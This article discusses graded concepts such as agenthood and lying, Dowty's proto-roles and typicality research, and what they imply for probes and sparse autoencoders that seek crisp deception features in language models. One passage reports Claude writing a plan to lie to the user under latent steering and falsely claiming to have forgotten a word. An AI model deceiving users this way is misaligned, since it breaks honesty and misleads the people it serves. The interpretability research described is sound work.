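# Graded cluster concepts and the search for crisp features inside language models

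## Background: thematic roles, concepts and features

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. In language models, which produce text by predicting one piece at a time, much of this research is a search for features, properties of the input that the model represents in its internal numbers. Researchers have reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script and deception. People seldom disagree about whether a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, but deception, harm and consent have arguable cases as well as clear ones, and a case can seem deceptive or harmful only to a degree. It is an open question what a search for a single clean feature should find for such a concept. Part of the answer may come from linguistics, where the notion of an "agent" raises a similar problem.

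Suppose a researcher is gathering texts to test candidates for a model's deception feature. One text is a story from *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022). Kevin finds an empty cigarette pack in the trash and confronts his wife Sally, who smokes in secret. Sally replies that Evelyn visited the day before and that Evelyn smokes. Both statements are true, but the pack is Sally's. The researcher has to decide whether the deception feature should be active on this story.

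Most philosophers hold that a speaker lies only if she asserts something she believes to be false. Sally instead relied on an implicature, a conclusion that the listener draws but the speaker never states. Wiegmann and colleagues tested fourteen stories of this kind on 400 people, who on balance judged that ten contained a lie. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, had reported nearly the opposite, with participants strongly rating only a couple of types of misleading truth as lies. People also differ over how much of a lie such an answer is. In an experiment by Antomo and colleagues, summarised by Wiegmann and colleagues, participants used a five-point scale on which 1 meant a clear lie. The median rating was 1 for outright falsehoods and 2 for misleading truths.

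These experiments were about the word "lie", and several philosophers who deny that Sally lied would still say that she deceived Kevin. Switching to the broader word "deceive" doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Weissman and Terkourafi cite work by Hardin in which English speakers found deceptive what Spanish speakers from eastern Ecuador considered polite. Someone still has to decide whether to label Sally's story "deceptive", and whether it is as clear a case as a flat denial.

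### Thematic roles

A thematic role is the part a participant plays in the event a verb describes. In "David cooked the bacon", David is the agent (the doer) and the bacon is the patient (the thing affected). In "Mary saw the smoke", Mary is an experiencer, someone who is aware of an event but doesn't necessarily control it.

The older view treats each role as a class with a definition. Gawron's lecture notes, *Aspect, Roles, and Lexical Semantics* (2007), list nine roles: agent, patient, theme (the thing that moves or has a location), experiencer, beneficiary, instrument, location, goal and source. They define an agent as the initiator of an action, capable of acting with volition. Many theories add the theta-criterion, a rule that each role goes to exactly one noun phrase and each noun phrase receives exactly one role. A noun phrase therefore cannot be an agent only to some degree. The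 classes matter because they predict grammar. For example, agents become subjects in many languages.

But even in an introductory list, some examples don't fit the roles cleanly. Gawron's examples of the agent role include "The magnet attracted the metal filings", though a magnet has no volition. He uses "The sun melted the ice" as an example of both a patient and a theme. "The Greeks outnumber the Cypriots" fits none of the nine roles. In 1991 the linguist Dowty proposed replacing such roles with bundles of properties, and a participant may have all, some or none of the properties in a bundle. The magnet has some of the properties that make David an agent, roughly as Sally's answer has the intent of a lie without the false statement.

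### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Two numbers can locate a point on a sheet of paper, and the thousands of numbers in an activation can locate a point in a higher-dimensional space in the same way.

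A direction is a line in that space, and a weighted sum of an activation's numbers measures how far the activation lies along it. For example, if a direction has weights (0.6, 0.8), a text with activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, while a text with activation (1, 0) scores 0.6. If the direction stands for furriness, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the model represents the first text as involving fur more strongly than the second.

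The linear representation hypothesis generalises this by treating a concept as a direction and the concept's strength as the distance along it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates two ideas within the hypothesis: concepts combine by addition, and a concept grows more intense as its vector gets longer.

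The linear representation hypothesis is false if it means that every feature is a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, and the survey lists positive findings for deception, sentiment and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues object that this claim is hard to falsify, and that a result for one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. A researcher therefore can't assume that deception is a direction just because sentiment is.

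For a graded concept, the distance along a direction matters as much as the direction itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats steady growth in a feature's strength along its direction as an extra property that a direction may lack. Even where the growth is steady, Beckmann and Queloz warn against always reading the distance as an amount. It may be an amount for weight or loudness, but for an entity such as a bridge, it more plausibly reflects how strongly the text indicates that entity. On its own, a middling reading on Sally's answer could therefore mean either a lesser deception or a weakly indicated one.

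### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activations, using labels that somebody has supplied (say, 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest). It takes an activation and outputs a score. A linear probe computes the score from a weighted sum, so training one means looking for the direction that best separates the two groups of examples.

A probe's results depend heavily on how the researcher chooses the labels. Lee and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for "black or white disc" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc or your disc" reached 99% at the best layer, although both pairs of labels describe the same board. If a probe for deception performs poorly, the model might likewise lack the concept, or its concept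 might have a different boundary from the researcher's label.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest texts score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one deceptive and one honest text, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For graded concepts, it matters that every text must be labelled positive or negative, including Sally's. It also matters that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector whose scores rise smoothly from 0 to 1 can do exactly as well as one whose scores jump.

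A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The motive for building one is superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, with the result that single neurons respond to unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Its input is an activation and its training target is that same activation. Its output is the rebuilt copy, but what researchers want is the intermediate step, the short list of dictionary entries that went into the copy. Each entry is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features", which hides the question of whether a latent matches anything the model itself represents.) In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, slightly relabelled,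 the copy is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the original activation, **x̂** the rebuilt one, and **b** a fixed offset. *F* is the number of latents in the dictionary, and *i* indexes them. **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that latent is active on this input. To get *f*ᵢ(**x**), the SAE takes a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. The penalty drives most of the latents to zero.

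Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Researchers train an SAE without labels for its latents, so they name the latents afterwards, based on the texts that activate them most. To find latents on a chosen topic, Templeton and colleagues ran prompts about it through the model and looked for latents that were active on all of them, and often also inactive on contrasting prompts. The examples they show under deception, power-seeking and manipulation cover the related concepts of secrecy, influence over others, treacherous turns and biding one's time. They caution that a model can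 represent lying without itself lying.

### Four tests of a crisp feature

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A crisp feature is a strict version of that, and it bundles together four claims that can come apart:

1. One unit. A single latent or direction stands for the concept, without help from a group of others.
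2. Two values. The activation is either near zero or near a typical "on" level, and rarely in between.
3. Few errors. The feature seldom misses (stays off when the concept is present) and seldom gives a false alarm (comes on when it is absent).
4. Causal effect. Turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would lead one to expect.

Even a very favourable case only partly passes these tests. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a latent for Arabic script in a small one-layer model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, so false alarms were few relative to how rare the script is. The latent did less well on the test of two values, because only 25% of the tokens were Arabic when it was barely active, compared with 98% when it was highly active. It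 was also inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent was active on exactly those instances, which counts against it on both the few-errors and one-unit tests. It passed the causal test, since setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

Misses are easier to overlook than false positives. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a latent for harmful requests. Inspecting the texts that activate it shows which harmful requests it catches but not which it misses. To measure misses, they had a language model write new texts resembling each latent's examples and counted how often the latent was active on them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on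 a fifth or fewer. These are a small minority, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the latents they sampled, which they note may favour simpler ones.

A 2024 check by Anthropic gave much worse results. It started from the concept instead of the latent's own examples. Claude rated passages of ordinary text for their relevance to brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, and the latents that Anthropic had earlier presented under those names were mostly inactive on the passages with the highest ratings. So a latent can be reliable on its own narrow topic and still miss most of the concept it is named after. This check is the relevant one for anyone who starts with a concept, as the researcher with the deception feature does.

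The causal test also has a weakness, because a latent can affect deceptive behaviour without being a latent for deception. When Templeton and colleagues raised the secrecy latent to five times its maximum, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user. But in another experiment they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Raising a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas made it reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, though neither of these is a latent for deception.

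Counting errors also requires knowing the correct answers. The Unicode standard supplies them for Arabic script by listing the characters, but for Sally's reply there are only people's judgements. If a latent for lying stayed off, some raters would say it had missed a lie and others would say it was right.

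## Proto-roles: agent and patient as bundles of properties

Linguists face the same difficulty we had in labelling Sally's reply, but on a larger scale, because a theory of thematic roles has to assign a role to every participant of every verb.

### The trouble with a fixed list of roles

A list of roles has to be short, since a rule such as "agents become subjects" is only useful if "agent" covers many verbs. It also has to include a role for every argument, which is a participant that the verb's meaning calls for, such as the eater and the food for "eat". Linguists have struggled to find a list that meets both requirements, as Levin explains in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (2019), a commentary on the 1991 paper in which Dowty proposed his alternative.

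A short list of roles leaves the boundaries between them unclear. Rissman and Majid (2019), in *Thematic roles*, give nine sentences that each contain something like an instrument, including a spoon for eating custard, a bucket for carrying milk, a train to Amsterdam and a bomb blast that destroys a factory. They challenge readers to find a definition that covers all nine without also covering every other kind of participant. A linguist can make the boundaries clear again by splitting the role into tools, containers, vehicles and so on, which Dowty called role fragmentation. But then the list grows with every verb that doesn't quite fit, and each rule applies to a narrower class, such as containers instead of all instruments.

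*Computational linking theory* (White, Reisinger and colleagues, 2016) describes the same choice facing people who build databases of labelled sentences. FrameNet has very many specific roles. PropBank has a few numbered roles, which predict grammar well but lump together unrelated meanings. VerbNet falls in between.

### Two bundles of properties

Dowty's alternative starts from what a verb guarantees about its arguments. "Assassinate" guarantees that the killer meant to do it, while "kill" does not, because people also kill by accident. Dowty called these guarantees lexical entailments. He picked out the ones that recur across many verbs and help determine which argument becomes the subject and which the object. They form two bundles, the Agent Proto-Role and the Patient Proto-Role, or Proto-Agent and Proto-Patient for short.

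| Proto-Agent: the participant... | Proto-Patient: the participant... |
|---|---|
| takes part in the event or state by choice (volition) | undergoes a change of state |
| is sentient or perceives something | is an incremental theme |
| causes an event, or a change of state in another participant | undergoes the causal effect of another participant |
| moves relative to another participant | stays still relative to another participant's movement |
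| (exists independently of the event) | (does not exist independently of the event, or does not exist at all) |

The least familiar entry is the incremental theme, an argument whose extent measures the progress of the event. When the mower has covered half the lawn, half the mowing is over, so the lawn is an incremental theme. Movement is on the agent list because of verbs such as "cross" and "enter", whose subjects may have no other agent-like property. The last row is in brackets because Dowty was unsure whether existence was relevant.

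The subject of "assassinate" has every Proto-Agent property and is clearly an agent. The object of "need" has only the last property on the patient list, since people can need things that don't exist. An argument can also have properties from both bundles. For example, the object of "frighten" can be sentient, like an agent, and undergo a change of state, like a patient.

On this account, the traditional roles are names for common combinations of properties. Levin gives two of Dowty's examples: an instrument has causation and movement without sentience, while an experiencer has sentience without volition or causation. This explains why linguists kept noticing instruments even though they couldn't define them. It also explains why they ranked agents above experiencers when predicting subjects, since an agent has all the properties of an experiencer and more.

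In Dowty's account, "Proto-Agent" and "Proto-Patient" are titles for two lists of properties. Levin stresses that no argument ever receives either label and that no rule of grammar in the account refers to them. A cluster concept, in the usual sense, applies once enough properties are present, but Dowty sets no threshold at which having some of the five Proto-Agent properties makes a participant a Proto-Agent.

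### How a graded bundle settles a two-way choice

Instead of a threshold, the theory has a comparison between the arguments of one verb. Dowty's Argument Selection Principle covers verbs that take both a subject and an object. The argument with the most Proto-Agent properties becomes the subject, and the argument with the most Proto-Patient properties becomes the object. The principle has two corollaries:

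- If two arguments have roughly equal numbers of both kinds of property, either can be the subject.
- If a verb has three arguments, the non-subject with more Proto-Patient properties becomes the direct object, and the other one goes into a prepositional phrase.

In the easy case of "Ana built the shed", Ana has all five agent properties, the shed has all five patient properties, and neither has any of the other's.

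In "Mary saw the smoke", Mary and the smoke are much closer in their number of agent properties. "See" guarantees that Mary perceives something and exists independently of the event, but not that she chose to look, caused anything or moved. She has two agent properties, and the smoke has at most one, independent existence. That difference is enough to make Mary the subject, although many linguists would call her an experiencer rather than an agent.

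The verbs "fear" and "frighten" show what happens when two arguments tie. Suppose Mary has a lasting fear of a dog. Mary is sentient and the dog causes her fear, so, leaving existence aside, each has one agent property. Neither has a patient property, because nothing is changing. The first corollary therefore allows either to be the subject, and English has a verb for each option: "Mary fears the dog" and "The dog frightens Mary". But "frighten" can also describe the dog startling Mary into a new mental state. Mary then has a patient property that the dog lacks, which makes her the better object and the dog the better subject.

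The participants in "Kim hugged Sandy" differ in a single property. The sentence implies that Kim took part by choice, but Sandy may not have. "Kim and Sandy hugged" implies that both did. With "collide", the property is movement. Sandy may have been standing still if Kim collided with her, but not if Kim and Sandy collided. "Smith debated Jones" and "Smith and Jones debated" describe the same situation, because the participants don't differ in any such property. An all-or-nothing definition of "agent" has trouble with these pairs, because Sandy is slightly less of an agent than Kim in "Kim hugged Sandy" but equally an agent in "Kim and Sandy hugged".

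Because the principle compares arguments, the same properties can lead to different outcomes. A computer-checked formalisation of Dowty's theory, also titled *Thematic Proto-Roles and Argument Selection*, lists the same agent properties, movement and independent existence, for the person someone kisses and for the subject of "enter", so no cut-off on an agent score could sort the two correctly. The person kissed becomes the object because the kisser also has volition, while the person entering a room becomes the subject because the room has nothing comparable.

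The comparison has a binary result even though the bundles are graded. A noun phrase either is or isn't the subject of its verb, and Mary is as fully the subject of "saw" as Ana is of "built". But these two clean grammatical classes don't show that the meanings behind them fall into two clean classes too. Likewise, a crisp feature for grammatical subjects in a language model would not be evidence of a crisp feature for agents.

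The second corollary works in a similar way for objects. "John hit the fence with the stick" and "John hit the stick against the fence" can describe the same blow, because "hit" doesn't guarantee that either thing changes. With "break", one of them has to change, and that one becomes the object. The fence breaks in "John broke the fence with the stick", and the stick breaks in "John broke the stick against the fence".

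Dowty also applied the bundles to verbs with a single argument, which many languages sort into two grammatical classes. The subject of an unergative verb behaves like the subject of a transitive verb, while the subject of an unaccusative verb behaves more like an object. He proposed that verbs whose subject acts by choice are consistently unergative and that verbs whose subject is an incremental theme are consistently unaccusative. "Sneeze" and "snore" are in between, because people can do either on purpose but usually don't. A language may have to put such a verb in one class or the other, but the verb's meaning doesn't determine which, and the class varies between languages. Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, study the choice between the two classes using human ratings of properties such as agentivity.

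### Ratings of real and nonsense sentences

Dowty based his argument on an analysis of English verbs. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects*, Kako (2006) ran five experiments to test whether ordinary speakers associate Dowty's properties with subjects and objects. Participants read simple sentences and rated each property by answering questions such as how likely it was that "the dax" moved. The sentences used nonsense nouns like "dax" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about particular people or things.

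In the first two experiments the verbs were real, and participants rated subjects as more agent-like and objects as more patient-like. In the third, the verbs as well as the nouns were nonsense words, as in "The rom mecked the zarg", and the result was the same. The fourth, a control, used properties unrelated to grammar, such as being liquid, and ratings of subjects and objects didn't differ. For the fifth, Kako put verbs that can't take an object, such as "fall" and "erupt", into sentences with one. Participants still rated the subject as more agent-like, and they adjusted the verb's meaning to fit.

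These results support Dowty's choice of properties better than they support his principle. The principle predicts the grammar from the properties, but participants who read about a rom mecking a zarg must have inferred the properties from the grammar, because "meck" has no meaning and therefore no entailments to count. They may know that these properties go with subjects, or they may connect subjects with a general idea of an agent and infer the properties from that.

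In *Semantic Proto-Roles* (2015), Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues moved from invented sentences to a large body of real ones. They first repeated Kako's experiment online with 16 people and the same twelve verbs, and got broadly the same result. Then they had one annotator rate sentences from PropBank, much of which comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. The annotator rated how likely it was, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), that each participant in an event caused it, chose to be involved, was aware of it, and so on. This took nearly 350 hours and covered more than 9,000 arguments.

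The agent properties again predicted subjects and the patient properties predicted objects, with causation the strongest predictor. The exception was being stationary, which was associated with subjects instead of objects, perhaps because the annotator judged whether a participant was stationary at all, and not relative to another participant as Dowty had specified. Levin points out that both Kako's study and this one left out incremental theme to keep the questions accessible to non-linguists, so one of Dowty's main patient properties remained untested.

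The annotations also allowed a test of role fragmentation. If traditional roles were right, a few combinations of properties should account for nearly all the arguments. Reisinger and colleagues simplified each rating to yes, no or unknown and found about 800 combinations across 11 properties. A few were common, but nearly three quarters of the 800 belonged to a long tail of rare ones. They illustrate the variety with the only three subjects of "kill" in their data that already had role labels:

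| Subject of "kill" | Caused it | Chose to be involved | Was aware of it | Was sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained woman who killed a client in a botched job | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| An antibody that kills a cell | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An assassin who killed a judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

VerbNet labels all three subjects as agents, though it defines an agent as someone who acts intentionally or consciously. By that definition the antibody shouldn't qualify, and the woman probably shouldn't either. The property ratings preserve these differences while still showing that all three subjects cause the event.

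The long tail is probably shorter than it looks, though. The annotator agreed only moderately with others in a pilot (an average kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with 11 ratings per argument, one unusual answer can turn a common combination into a rare one. Some of the variety also comes from the nouns, as Reisinger and colleagues acknowledge. The antibody lacks awareness because it's an antibody, not because of what "kill" means, whereas Dowty's theory is about the meanings of verbs. But a researcher who wants to find agents or deceivers in text has to deal with particular cases, whether the variety comes from the verb or the noun.

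### One kind of agent, several kinds of patient

White and colleagues used the same ratings to compare Dowty's approach with the traditional one. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether an argument was a subject, a direct object or an oblique (a noun phrase introduced by a preposition). Some classifiers received a role label from PropBank or VerbNet, and others received the property ratings. The team scored each classifier by F1 (maximum 1), which combines how often its predictions of a category are right with the share of that category's members it finds.

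PropBank labels outperformed the property ratings when the classifiers could take a verb's other arguments into account. The labels scored 0.92 for subjects, 0.83 for objects and 0.73 for obliques, while the ratings scored 0.91, 0.77 and 0.48. This is evidence against the idea that graded properties are simply a better replacement for roles, but it is weaker than it first appears because PropBank's numbered roles already group participants in a way that predicts grammar well. VerbNet's labels are closer to traditional roles, and on the smaller set of sentences that have them, they beat the property ratings by just 0.02 for subjects and 0.01 for objects. The large gap was for obliques. White and colleagues suggest that Dowty's properties do badly there because he designed them to separate subjects from everything else.

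The same experiment also supports Dowty's claim that the choice of subject depends on comparing the participants, not on how agent-like each one is on its own. On the full set of sentences, classifiers given only one argument at a time did worse. With property ratings, the score for subjects fell from 0.91 to 0.82 and the score for objects from 0.77 to 0.68.

White and colleagues then tested whether Dowty's two bundles would emerge from the ratings without being specified in advance. They used a mixture model, a statistical method that assumes the data come from a fixed number of hidden groups and estimates what each group is like. The groups here were roles, each with a typical rating for every property and a tendency to appear as subject, object or oblique. The researchers chose only the number of roles, and tried every number from two to six.

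Whatever the number of roles, one had high values on exactly Dowty's Proto-Agent properties and low or neutral values on his Proto-Patient properties. No comparable role emerged for patients. With two roles, the second was defined mostly by the properties it lacked. With three, it split in two according to causation and physical existence, and further roles kept appearing as the number rose. Rissman and Majid describe a related analysis by White and two colleagues that found one clear agent cluster and four patient-like ones.

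Agents weren't entirely uniform either. With four or more roles, the model also had a second, weaker agent role for subjects that act without being sentient, such as the antibody or, with six roles, companies. Still, the agent properties form a much more coherent cluster than the patient properties, which seem to be several different things under one heading. Dowty's lists give no hint of this difference, since both bundles have five properties and a familiar name. Giving a set of properties a single name, such as "deception", therefore doesn't guarantee that they form a single cluster.

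### Does counting work?

The properties on Dowty's lists are not independent, so a count can include the same thing twice. Volition requires sentience, because only something sentient can choose. If one participant causes a change in another, the second necessarily undergoes a change. Dowty tried to show that each property could occur alone, as with the object of "need", but he accepted that most of the agent properties presuppose existence. Levin regards this dependence as partly an advantage, because it explains why the properties go together, a question critics had raised.

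The dependence also raises the possibility that something simpler underlies the agent bundle. Davis and Koenig (2000), in *Linking as constraints on word classes in a hierarchical lexicon*, argue for tying the choice of subject to classes of verbs. Levin reports their suggestion that the agent properties may reduce to control over how the event unfolds. Volition, causation and the other properties would then be signs of control, which would fit the tight agent cluster that White and colleagues found. Someone searching for a single feature could then look for control rather than agenthood itself.

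A more damaging objection is that one of the properties outranks the others. Davis and Koenig point out that a participant with the causation property is always the subject, whatever properties the other participant has. *Dowtyian Proto-Properties and Lexical Mapping Theory* (Ackerman and Moore, 2001) discusses a Finnish sentence meaning that a joke made some women laugh. The joke is the subject, even though the women are sentient and the joke isn't. In later work, Koenig and Davis proposed that sentience and volition determine the subject when there is no causer, and that movement determines it when those are missing too. The number of properties each participant has would then be irrelevant.

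Dowty had conceded that causation probably matters most, and the annotations of Reisinger and colleagues support this. The formalisation of Dowty's theory includes a case where counting properties gives the wrong prediction. "Arrive" patterns with the unaccusative verbs, but a simple count would group it with verbs of deliberate action, because its subject has two agent properties (it moves and exists independently) and one patient property (it undergoes a change of state). This is expected if causation and volition matter most, since "arrive" guarantees neither.

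Ackerman and Moore defend counting by limiting what it has to explain. In the Finnish sentence, a suffix meaning "cause to" adds the joke to a verb that already means "laugh", and they propose a separate rule that makes any causer added in this way the subject. They admit that this is no different from what every other theory does with such verbs. Another of Davis and Koenig's challenges is that nothing in Dowty's principle rules out "A Porsche yearns for the president" as a way of saying that the president wants a Porsche, because "yearn" has no direct object and the principle only covers verbs that do. Here Ackerman and Moore use a score from Dowty's later work:

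$$\text{loading} = (\text{number of Proto-Agent properties}) - (\text{number of Proto-Patient properties})$$

The president scores 1 for being sentient, and the Porsche scores −1 because it need not exist. The noun phrase with the higher score becomes the subject, so "the president" is the subject of "yearn".

These replies save the theory by adding rules, and the scores depend on which properties the analyst chooses to list. For "fall", Ackerman and Moore list only one property, being causally affected, and get the right answer. If they had also listed movement, as the formalisation does for "arrive", the score would have been 0.

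A weighted sum would deal with causation more directly. Suppose causation is worth 10 points, volition and sentience 3 each, and movement 1. A causer then always outranks a participant with the other three properties, which add up to only 7, and a participant with volition or sentience outranks one with only movement. These weights reproduce Koenig and Davis's ranking in every case it covers. Their objection therefore rules out counting every property equally, but agenthood could still be a matter of having more or fewer of several properties.

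In 2011, the linguist Scott Grimm proposed an alternative that uses no score. It arranges combinations of agent properties in a lattice, a diagram with the full set at one end and the empty set at the other. One combination ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and more. Someone who kisses has volition, movement and existence, which include all the agent properties of the person kissed, so the kisser ranks higher. In the tie between "fear" and "frighten", one participant has sentience and the other has causation. Neither set contains the other, so neither ranks higher, and both verbs are possible. Levin reports that Grimm tested the lattice against systems of grammatical case, the noun endings that mark roles in many languages, and found that each case covered a connected region of the diagram.

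These schemes compare partial cases of lying differently. Sally intended to mislead Kevin but said nothing false. Someone who gives a wrong train time by mistake says something false but doesn't intend to mislead. If both properties count equally, the two cases are equally close to being lies. If intent has more weight, Sally's is closer. On a lattice, the two can't be compared. A researcher who asks people to rate both on a scale from 1 to 5 has already assumed that the lattice is wrong, because any two ratings can be compared.

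### Agent and patient as core categories

Some psychologists think "agent" and "patient" are basic categories of human thought, possibly innate, and not just convenient names for combinations of properties. Rissman and Majid review the evidence and find it strong for these two roles, weaker for recipients and goals, and weakest for instruments.

Some of the evidence for general agent and patient roles comes from how fast people recognise them. Hafri and colleagues showed adults pictures of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, for as little as 37 milliseconds, and the adults could still say at above-chance rates who was performing the action. In a later experiment, participants only had to find a particular person, such as the one in the blue shirt, so roles were irrelevant to the task. They were still slower when the target's role switched between agent and patient from one picture to the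 next. Since the actions differed from picture to picture, something more general than "pusher" or "kicker" must have carried over.

The distinction also appears in people who haven't learned it from a language. Six-month-old infants interpret a reaching hand in terms of the object it is reaching for. Deaf children whose parents don't sign often invent their own gestures, and they put the gestures for agents and patients in consistent positions. New sign languages have developed ways to distinguish agents from patients within a generation or two. One survey of 190 established languages found none that used the same case marking for agents and patients of transitive verbs but a different one for the single argument of an intransitive verb.

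Rissman and Majid point out limits to this evidence. The surveys depend on the researchers' own rough sense of what an agent is, and at least a few Iranian languages mark agents and patients alike for some pronouns. Most importantly, the studies show that people separate agents from patients but provide little evidence about how either category is structured. People might even be separating agents from everything else, which would fit the finding that patients are a mixed group.

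Much of the evidence is therefore compatible with Dowty's bundles. People can distinguish two categories quickly and from infancy even if both have unclear edges, just as they can tell red from orange. Rissman and Majid accept that no one can define the roles by necessary and sufficient conditions, and they treat a prototype structure as a serious possibility. The evidence does challenge Dowty's refusal to label anyone an agent or a patient. If people slow down when a target changes from agent to patient, they seem to be representing the role itself, not only the separate facts that someone is moving or causing something. Rissman and Majid count the experiment with the rom and the zarg as further evidence for this view, though it was designed to test Dowty's.

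Five experiments with cartoon pictures tested both ideas together. Each picture showed one faceless figure acting on another, for example by kicking it, and one of the two had a red dot. In the first experiment, 42 students sorted 24 pictures into two piles three times, in any way they liked. At some point 93% of them separated harmful actions from helpful ones, but only 52% separated pictures in which the agent had the dot from those in which the patient did. The experimenter then sorted the pictures that way for the rest and asked them to explain the division, and half of them couldn't.

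Later experiments made the task easier by telling participants after each of 24 training pictures whether they had chosen the right pile. Even so, 25% to 40% of them failed to work out the categories. This failure rate is surprising if "agent" is a basic category of thought, but it doesn't refute the idea, because people can use a category automatically without being able to reason about it. The participants who succeeded then sorted new pictures, many with less clear-cut agents and patients. They generalised as Dowty's properties predict, although the pictures contained no subjects, objects or verbs.

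## What "graded" can mean: typicality, membership, vagueness and amount

Calling a concept like agenthood or lying "graded" can mean several things. In the experiment by Antomo and colleagues, the median rating for misleading truths like Sally's was 2, on a five-point scale where 1 meant a clear lie. A 2 could mean that the answer is an unusual example of a lie but still a lie, that it is a lie only to some degree, that the participant couldn't decide, or that it is a lie but not a bad one. A researcher who trains a probe on ratings like these needs to know which of these the probe is learning.

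| | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | How good an example of a category something is | A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, but both are birds |
| Degree of membership | How far something belongs to the category at all | Bookends might be furniture only to some extent |
| Vagueness | Whether the category has a clear cut-off | Nobody can say at which millimetre a growing child becomes tall |
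| Amount | How much there is of some quantity | A broken leg is a more severe harm than a bruise |
| Disagreement | Whether people give the same answer | Some people call an olive a fruit and others don't |

Disagreement between participants can be mistaken for any of these kinds of gradedness when their answers are averaged. If half the participants rate a story 1 and the other half rate it 5, the mean is 3, just as it would be if everyone had chosen 3.

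Amount (how serious a lie is) is easy to confuse with membership (how clearly something is a lie). A white lie about a birthday present is trivial but clearly a lie. Sally's answer is more serious, because it hides something more important, but it is less clearly a lie.

### Family resemblance

The idea of a cluster concept owes much to Wittgenstein (1953), who argued that the things a word applies to need not have anything in common and can instead be linked by a family resemblance. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) illustrates this with four items, AB, BC, CD and DE, where each letter is an attribute. Every item shares a letter with at least one other, but no letter appears in all four.

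They predicted that the most typical members of a category would share the most attributes with the other members. They weighted each attribute by the number of items that have it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. In the example, B, C and D each have a weight of 2, while A and E each have a weight of 1. BC and CD therefore score 4 and should seem better examples than AB and DE, which score 3.

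To test this on real categories, Rosch and Mervis chose 20 members each of furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. The weapons ranged from a gun, the most typical, to words, a foot and a screwdriver. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, then compared the resulting scores with typicality ratings from an earlier study. The rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94 in every category, where 1 means that two orderings match exactly and around 0 means that they are unrelated.

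Four of the six categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which doesn't distinguish fruit from other foods such as bread. But the most typical members of a category had more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. For weapons, the counts were 9 and 0.

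Rosch and Mervis suggest that people remain convinced that all members of a category have something in common because they are thinking of the best examples. A researcher who collects only textbook lies could make the same mistake. Those lies would all combine a false statement with an intent to mislead, so a detector that required both would look perfect until it was tested on a case like Sally's.

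Familiarity doesn't explain typicality very well. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of rugs, which people can see as often as tables, though tables are much more typical furniture. Typicality also varies in categories whose members have a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis used pictures of chairs, cars and four other kinds of object, and many attributes applied to every picture of a given kind. Participants still rated some chairs as better examples than others, and attributes shared by only some of the chairs predicted which ones.

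### Better and worse odd numbers

Ratings like these can't show whether a poor example only partly belongs to its category. The instructions for the pictures used the worst rating both for very poor examples and for things outside the category, so a bizarre chair and something that isn't a chair could get the same score.

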